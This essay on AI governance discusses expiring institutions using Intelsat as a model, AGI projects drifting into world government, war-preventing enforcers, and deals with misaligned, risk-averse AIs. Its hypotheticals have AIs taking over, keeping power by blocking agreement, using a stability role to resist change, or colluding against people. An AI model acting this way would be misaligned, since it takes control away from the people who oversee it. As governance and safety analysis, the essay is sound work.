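In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people reauthorize them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill finds such limits most compelling on questions people aren't yet wise enough to decide, such as the rights of AIs and the use of space.

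His historical model is Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how it worked. The United States could have gone ahead alone. Under the interim agreements it held 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some of the Europeans.

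In return for these favourable terms, the United States, the strongest member, accepted that its advantage would be temporary and agreed to negotiate again. Talks began in 1969, and it gave up that advantage under the definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, ended management by the American company COMSAT after a transition, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

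The United States had good reasons to do so. It needed foreign countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it wanted their goodwill in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. An AI that ran everything it needed would have neither reason. The interim rules also stayed in force during the talks, for about nine years in all. That did little harm in a satellite network, but an AI that kept its powers until everyone agreed on a replacement could keep them indefinitely by preventing agreement. An expiry date therefore protects people only if the AI's authority ends even when talks fail.

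The length of the term is also hard to set. Twenty years is short for a human government but might be very long for a machine that thinks thousands of times faster. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead end after a certain amount of computation. If the limit were 20 times the computation that the world performs in the first year, and the yearly amount doubled every year, the law would expire early in the fifth year.

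MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give a further reason for temporary arrangements, arguing that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm other powers and stop rivals from catching up. It might give power back, but only if it chose to.

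Taking this possibility seriously makes MacAskill and Hadshar more favourable to a project run by a coalition of democracies, under rules that expire after a fixed number of years. Designing a world government is very hard, and people would probably do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, because a country that feared subjugation might steal the AI or attack the project. MacAskill and Hadshar say they hold these conclusions weakly, and they don't claim that such a project would be best all things considered.

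A simple calculation illustrates the advantage of a coalition. If each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four leaders would have to act together, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes the leaders' choices are independent, although the same crisis might tempt all of them. A commenter added that voters in different countries might divide along the same ideological lines, in effect forming one global electorate and creating a single point of failure.

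What people would do during the term matters as much as its length. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future. A society could pursue this without knowing what that future is, just as a teenager can get a good education without knowing what career she wants. He contrasts this approach with designing a utopia, which has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which helps little when many huge problems arrive together.

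His provisional list of what such a society needs includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and a wide range of futures still possible. Open conflict fails the first two requirements, and permanent unity fails the third. But he also wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, and a misaligned AI responsible for maintaining stability could use that role as an excuse to resist any change.

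### Unity that only prevents war

A unified order could also be limited to preventing war. Its enforcer would stop anyone from starting a war or building the means to win one, and leave people and AIs to settle everything else among themselves. The jointly built force in Moorhouse's essay could do this. It might also temporarily stop anyone from claiming resources in space. MacAskill warns in his Forethought essay that a country or company with a temporary lead could use these resources to make its advantage permanent, since the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. One of his suggestions is a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

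How powerful such an enforcer must be depends on whom it protects. In the earlier example, two AIs have strengths of 50 and 48, humanity has a strength of 5, and the stronger coalition always wins. If either AI attacks alone, the others can already defeat it together, so a small enforcer would add some safety without threatening anyone. But if the AIs combine against people, their strength is 98. To defeat them with humanity's help, the enforcer needs a strength of more than 93, nearly twice that of either AI. To remain weaker than everyone else together, it needs less than 103.

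The gap between these limits is always twice humanity's strength. If the AIs grow tenfold and humanity doesn't, the enforcer's strength has to stay between 975 and 985, a margin of about 1 per cent. As humanity becomes relatively weaker, almost any enforcer strong enough to protect it could also rule it.

The enforcer's mandate may not stay narrow either. A chip factory or a research project might be the start of a weapon, so a thorough enforcer would have to watch nearly everything. A reader of the AI Futures Project scenario objected that Consensus-1, the AI that enforces the treaty there, would mean the "heat-death" of human agency. That is probably too strong if people can still redesign the enforcer, but it seems about right if they can't.

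### If the parties are misaligned AIs

These proposals mostly assume that the parties are human powers whose AIs obey them. Moorhouse's main example is a treaty between governments, and MacAskill and Hadshar start by assuming that alignment is achievable. Misaligned AIs acting for themselves might not want the same deals.

The large gain in Moorhouse's example comes from using a logarithm to value units. A party that valued every unit equally would value the contest at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from an equal split. An AI might well value units equally. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has an even chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, people would have to offer it more than half of everything.

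Two such AIs could still gain from a treaty by avoiding the destruction of war. If war would destroy a fifth of the 10,000 units, settling saves 2,000, whatever each side's odds of winning. The surplus therefore doesn't shrink as they learn who would win, so Moorhouse's reason for hurrying no longer applies. They might still hurry for other reasons, such as fear of a sudden shift in power.

Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that even misaligned ones would prefer a safe payment to a risky rebellion. They calculate that a very risk-averse AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over would cooperate for about $394 if it was 51 per cent confident that people would pay. The method fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. With the kind of risk aversion they recommend, no sum would persuade an AI that was 95 per cent sure of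 victory and 90 per cent sure of payment. Developers would therefore have to make these deals with early, weaker systems. Training would also have to shape the AI's attitude to risk even where it had failed to shape its goals. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that it can, because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

Enforcement might be easier between AIs than between governments, but if *AGI Ruin* is right, people couldn't take part in the bargain.

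Moorhouse's general case for early deals is that they benefit everyone who signs and harm nobody else. But a treaty between two misaligned AIs could benefit both of them by harming people. Even if people took part in the negotiations, the terms could be dreadful for them. Suppose that each AI has a 49.5 per cent chance of winning a three-way contest and people have a 1 per cent chance. On Moorhouse's assumptions, each AI would accept anything above about 95 units out of 10,000, and people would accept anything above 1.1. People would then be better off accepting two units than fighting, and the AIs would need their consent only if people could otherwise spoil the deal. The United States and its allies do better in the AI Futures Project scenario because one of the three AIs is aligned and negotiates for them.

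The case for pluralism weakens too. Moorhouse values a division of power partly because holders of different moral views can then trade. But a universe divided between an AI that only makes paperclips and one that only makes staples would be of no use to people.

People might still have something to trade with an AI that is better than them at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives the example of such an AI that is short of computing power. It might prefer to spend each extra chip on its own goals and have people look after its servers in exchange for something it can easily make, such as a vaccine. That arrangement stops working once chips are plentiful, or once the land and energy that people use are worth more to the AI than their labour. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them the Earth, since it could have the rest of the Sun's output.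 An AI that didn't care at all would also take the roughly one billionth of that output that reaches the Earth, if nothing stopped it.

Expiry dates would also offer less protection with AIs than with human leaders. If four AIs had to agree to abolish the date, and each had a 90 per cent chance of wanting to, all four would agree 66 per cent of the time even if their choices were independent. If four human leaders each had a 20 per cent chance, all four would agree 0.16 per cent of the time.

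The arrangements most likely to protect people are therefore those that human governments put into effect before their AIs can act alone. Governments could limit how many chips any one AI controls, keep humans in control of shutting down data centres, and postpone claims on space. They would still know little about the systems they were restraining, so they would have good reason to make short-term agreements and to commit only a small part of what they might later want back.
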